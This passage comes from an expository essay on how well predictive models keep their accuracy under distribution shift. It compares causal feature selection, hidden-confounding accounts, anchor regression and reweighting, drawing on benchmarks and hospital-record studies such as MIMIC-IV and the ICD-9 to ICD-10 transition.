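The theory behind causal features concerns the worst case over shifts of any size. Nastl and Hardt ran simulations that confirmed an older finding that causal features give the best accuracy in a new environment only when the shift is strong. On this view, the shifts in the 16 tasks are mild, so leaving out predictive features loses more accuracy than it preserves.

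They also offer a theoretical reason why using everything might work. They argue that if environments differ only in how heavily each kind of case is weighted, the best classifier in one environment is the best in all of them. This is true when the weights depend only on the features (covariate shift), but it can fail when they also depend on the outcome. Suppose 40% of patients with certain features are sick, so the best prediction for them is "healthy". If another hospital has twice as many sick patients with those features and the same number of healthy ones, 57% of them are sick and the best prediction is "sick".

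Another explanation is that causal relations themselves vary. Nastl and Hardt mention evidence that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. If shifts are mild, a stable model would work but the developer doesn't need one, whereas if the mechanism that produces the target changes, no choice of features can make a model stable.

### The hidden-confounding account

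Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues propose a third explanation in *When Shift Happens* (2025). They suppose that a hidden confounder U affects both the features and the target, and that its distribution differs between environments. The distributions of the features and the target, and the relation between them, may then all change together, so methods that rely on one of these staying fixed will fail.

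Extra features can help because they carry information about U. In the example above, suppose nobody recorded C, but the developer has a noisy indicator of it, P = C + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The best source model predicts X1 + P/2. Its error is 1.5 in the source and 2.5 in the target, compared with 2 and 6 for X1 alone. P is not a cause of Y, and {X1, P} is not a stable set, because the best prediction in the target is X1 + P/2 + 1. Using P still prevents most of the increase in error. The researchers who built WhyShift, another benchmark of tabular data from 2023, had similarly concluded from their own experiments that developers should collect further features that make the relation between features and target more stable.

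The formal argument uses mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and is zero when they are independent. I(A; B | C) is the same quantity when C is already known. Let E be the environment, Φ the features a model has learned and Ŷ its prediction. Reddy and colleagues show that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Φ; Y | E) + ½ [ I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Φ) ] + ½ [ I(Φ; E) − I(Φ; E | Y) ] − I(Φ; Y | Ŷ).

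The first term is the information that the features give about the target within an environment. The brackets measure the different kinds of shift, and the last term is information that the features contain but the prediction does not use. Reddy and colleagues argue that if U affects both the features and the target, and the features are either all causes or all effects of the target, both brackets are zero. A model should therefore learn each environment's own relations as fully as possible, not only the relations that all environments share.

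The cancellation does not always happen, however. Suppose every patient at one hospital has an unrecorded condition and no patient at the other does. The condition raises the chances of a positive test and of illness, each from 10% to 90%, and the test result has a negligible effect on illness. Within either hospital, the test gives almost no information about illness, so the first term is close to zero. In the pooled data, with equal numbers from each hospital, test and illness agree for 82% of patients. That is 0.32 bits of information, nearly all of which must come from the part in brackets.

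The argument for adding indicators of U also assumes that the environment changes only U. This assumption fails in the earlier chest X-ray example, where image style is an indicator of the hospital department but a model that uses style alone is unstable.

### What the experiments on hidden confounding found

Reddy and colleagues first demonstrated the problem on simulated data. Within each environment Y rose with X, but a linear regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. IRM and two other methods for dataset shift produced a similar error. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and standard deviation, recovered the correct direction. A hospital could calculate these statistics from its own patients' features without waiting for outcomes. In another simulation, each additional indicator of U reduced the error.

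They then measured the shifts in eight TableShift datasets and found all four kinds in every one. They take this as a sign of hidden confounding, but a change in the target's own mechanism could produce the same pattern. For example, states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so one household may receive them while an identical household in another state does not.

The measurements themselves are also unreliable. For hospital readmission, the estimates are 0.07 for I(Y; E), 0.11 for I(X; E | Y), 0.10 for I(X; E) and 2.03 for I(Y; E | X). The first two must add up to the same number as the last two, because each pair adds up to the total shift in the joint distribution. But the sums are 0.18 and 2.13. The last estimate is also impossible for a yes-or-no outcome, which contains at most 1 bit. So the figures cannot show how large the change in P(Y | X) was.

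The accuracy results are more useful. The table gives average accuracy in new environments for the feature sets Nastl and Hardt defined. Group DRO trains for the worst-performing group, and V-REx penalises differences in loss between environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
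| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Nearly all of XGBoost's improvement came from adding the arguably causal features. The remaining features added only 0.3 points, and they slightly reduced accuracy for three of the other methods. These are averages over five random choices of settings, so differences of a point or less may mean little. Still, the table gives much clearer support for including plausible causes than for including every feature.

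### Medical records from later years

The medical studies differ in whether the developer had any data from the new period or place. Lemmon and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Feature Selection Methods for Preserving Machine Learning Performance*, had none when they trained their first models. They trained logistic regressions on patients from 2008–2010 in MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, and tested them on later groups, up to 2017–2019. The models predicted death in hospital, a long stay, sepsis and invasive ventilation.

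The model that used all the features performed significantly worse in 2017–2019 for long stays and sepsis. Lemmon and colleagues tried three ways of choosing fewer features: the lasso, retraining the model with features removed to see which ones matter, and causal feature selection. The first two kept between 3.7% and 12.6% of the features and performed about as well as the full model in both periods, so they did not make the model more robust. Causal selection gave mixed results. Its larger feature set made the predicted probabilities more accurate in the later period, but only for long stays, and did not harm performance in the earlier period.

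Refitting worked better. Lemmon and colleagues kept the features that the first two methods had chosen from the 2008–2010 data and retrained the models on 2017–2019 data. The retrained models generally did as well as new models that used every feature. The chosen features had therefore remained useful over the decade, and the old models' main problem was their outdated coefficients.

In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) kept all the features and reweighted the patients. In October 2015, US hospitals switched diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10. The official conversion was ambiguous for 27% of codes and had no match for 3%. A model trained on insurance claims up to 2013 lost accuracy slowly, then rapidly in the last three months of 2015.

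Lee and colleagues used those three months to adjust the older data. Their method weights each earlier patient so that diagnosis codes occur about as often as they do in the new data. The weights also match the average of a learned summary of each patient's history to its average in the new data. The predictive model then trains on the weighted patients. The method requires recent records but no recent outcomes.

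They tested six types of neural network on claims from 2016 onwards, predicting heart failure and stroke 90, 180 or 360 days ahead. Weighting improved the area under the precision-recall curve in every case, by between 0.002 and 0.020. For strokes 360 days ahead, one network's score rose from 0.570 to 0.590. Both versions of this model were weak, because half the patients in the data went on to have the disease and random guessing would score 0.5.

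They also report a much larger gain over training on the three new months alone. Adding the weighted older patients raised the AUC for predicting heart failure 360 days ahead from 0.58 to 0.66. That comparison did not include unweighted older patients, so the improvement may come mostly from having more data. Weighting also can't repair a code whose meaning has changed, just as it can't correct readings from the miscalibrated heart-rate monitors.

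### Medical records from other hospitals

Researchers converted patient records from the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and South Korea to a common format and used them to predict which patients would still be taking opioids long after surgery. Their best model, a lasso regression trained on 41,929 patients, had an AUC of 0.75 at the development site and an average of 0.69 at the others. Models that used features selected across sites did significantly better in the external tests than models that used only features selected at the development site.

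The researchers applied feature selection to the external datasets as well as to the original one, so this was not a test on unseen sites. The outcome was also far more common in some places, affecting 14.6% of patients in the development data but 44.2% in the UK data. The meta-analysis *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* reports a pooled AUC of 0.794, with extremely high variation between studies. It treats patients who took opioids before surgery as a separate prediction problem from those who did not. This suggests one reason for the variation, since a site's mix of the two groups could affect both the outcome rate and the usefulness of each feature.

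The best evidence for a method based on stability comes from Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. They combined nine databases from the United States, Europe and China, with about 400,000 patients. Their models predicted circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and blood levels of lactate and creatinine. For the main tests, they trained on six databases and kept three for evaluation only because these differed most from the rest: one from Chicago-area hospitals with sparser records, one from a Chinese children's hospital, and one from a Chinese hospital, covering only patients with suspected infections.

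Londschien and colleagues tested both ordinary anchor regression and their own version, which uses decision trees instead of a linear formula. The original method's guarantee does not cover the tree version, but a tree's prediction stays constant beyond the range of its training data, which limits how far it can go wrong on unusual patients.

The anchor penalty helped most in the databases least like the training data. It reduced the error by about 1% in several databases and by about 3% in the children's hospital. These are small improvements, but Londschien and colleagues note that many other methods had shown little benefit over simple baselines in intensive care. The mixed or negative results they list include *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022), which tested algorithms that look for properties that stay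 constant over time.

Londschien and colleagues then asked how useful external data is to a hospital that has some patients of its own. They found that with very few local patients, the hospital should use the external model as it is. With more, it should refit that model to its own data. Beyond a certain point, a model trained only on local data is best, and the external data adds nothing. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had estimated that quadrupling the external data helps about as much as doubling the local data.

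Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, found a similar pattern with two hospitals. They trained separate models on 94,458 records from MIMIC-IV and 25,062 from a university hospital in Dresden to predict death, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission to intensive care within 72 hours. Local models generally did better than imported ones when there were enough local data.

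They mainly asked whether complex models transfer less well. They compared simple models (logistic regression and decision trees), additive models like the one that revealed the asthma rule, and two more flexible types, XGBoost and neural networks. For each model, they measured how much its AUC fell at the other hospital and how far that AUC was below the best imported model's. The simple and additive models transferred significantly better than the flexible ones. They also needed fewer local patients to work well, while the flexible models were best only with large local datasets.

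Bohlen and colleagues gave every model the same 28 features, mostly vital signs and laboratory results. They excluded treatments and reasons for admission because these are more likely to vary between hospitals, but they did not test this judgement by training models with the excluded features. The features they kept still depended on local practice. Respiratory rate was missing for 42% of patients in Dresden and 0.2% in Boston, while lactate was missing for 0.3% in Dresden and 40% in Boston. The average anion gap, which is calculated from other blood results, was 6.2 in Dresden and 14.1 in Boston. A difference that large may reflect how the hospitals measure or calculate it as well as differences between their patients.

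### Why a benchmark may be unable to show a benefit

Miller and colleagues compared many models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) and found that those with higher accuracy in the training environment usually had higher accuracy elsewhere. Where this holds, a developer can choose a model by its accuracy in the training environment, and giving up some of that accuracy for stability looks like a mistake.

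In the small model, whether this pattern appears depends on the new value of θ. Predictors that gave X2 weights of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 were increasingly accurate at the source, where θ = 1, but their ranking reversed at θ = −1. At a new hospital where θ = 0.8, their errors are 1, 0.71 and 0.62, so the ranking stays the same and local accuracy is a good guide.

Teney and colleagues showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023) that such reversals also occur outside simulations. They argue that earlier comparisons could have missed these reversals because of the models included. If every model in a comparison gives X2 about the same weight, the results cannot show what happens when a model ignores X2.

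Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) go further in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that many popular benchmarks lack shifts that would penalise a model for using unstable features. They see a strong positive relation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy on other distributions as a sign that a benchmark cannot measure the benefit of removing those features.

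This is a fair criticism of using such benchmarks to decide whether a method works. But the benchmarks are still relevant to a developer, who also needs to know how often harmful shifts occur. If researchers kept only the datasets where unstable features fail, every benchmark would favour stable models, regardless of how the models perform in most hospitals.

The small model gives a rough estimate of how likely the stable predictor is to lose 16 times out of 16. Suppose θ is 1 in training and varies normally around 1 in new environments. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the stable predictor beats the full one in about 11% of environments, so the probability of 16 losses is about 16%. With a standard deviation of 1, it wins in about 32% of environments, and the probability of 16 losses is about 0.2%. Nastl and Hardt's tasks differ from the small model, and their causal sets lacked some causes.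 But if the tasks were comparable, the result would be consistent with moderate shifts and hard to reconcile with large ones.

### Where the results conflict

Londschien and colleagues found a benefit from a causal approach, while Nastl and Hardt found none. Nastl and Hardt restricted models to causes, which discards the information in all other features. Londschien and colleagues instead used anchor regression, which keeps every feature and changes the coefficients only as much as the developer's chosen penalty requires. Their three most unusual databases were also a harder test than many benchmark splits.

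The choice of measure may matter too. If a model's predictions of lactate are too high by the same amount for every patient at a new hospital, the squared error increases, but the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, stays the same. Anchor regression is designed to reduce this kind of average error. Reporting only AUC could hide the improvement, and reporting only accuracy would show it only where predictions cross the cut-off between the two classes.

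The evidence on complex models also conflicts. XGBoost had the highest accuracy in new environments in the experiments by Reddy and colleagues, but flexible models transferred worst between Boston and Dresden. Most of the tabular benchmarks train models on several environments, while Bohlen and colleagues trained on one hospital at a time. A flexible model trained at a single hospital cannot separate patterns specific to that hospital from general ones. The two groups also used different outcomes, features and measures, so nobody yet knows which difference explains the conflicting results.

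Feature selection appeared to help in the opioid study but not on the later years of MIMIC-IV. The opioid researchers could use information from the other sites to choose features, whereas Lemmon and colleagues used only the earliest years. In their review of clinical prediction methods, Ploddi and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that use data from the target population to help a model transfer to it from methods that work without such data and aim at a range of possible populations.

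Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical problems where causal methods may still be useful: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital when the records software changes. Researchers can test the software problem with existing records from before and after such a change. The pneumonia problem is much harder to turn into a benchmark because the original data contain no patients treated at home.
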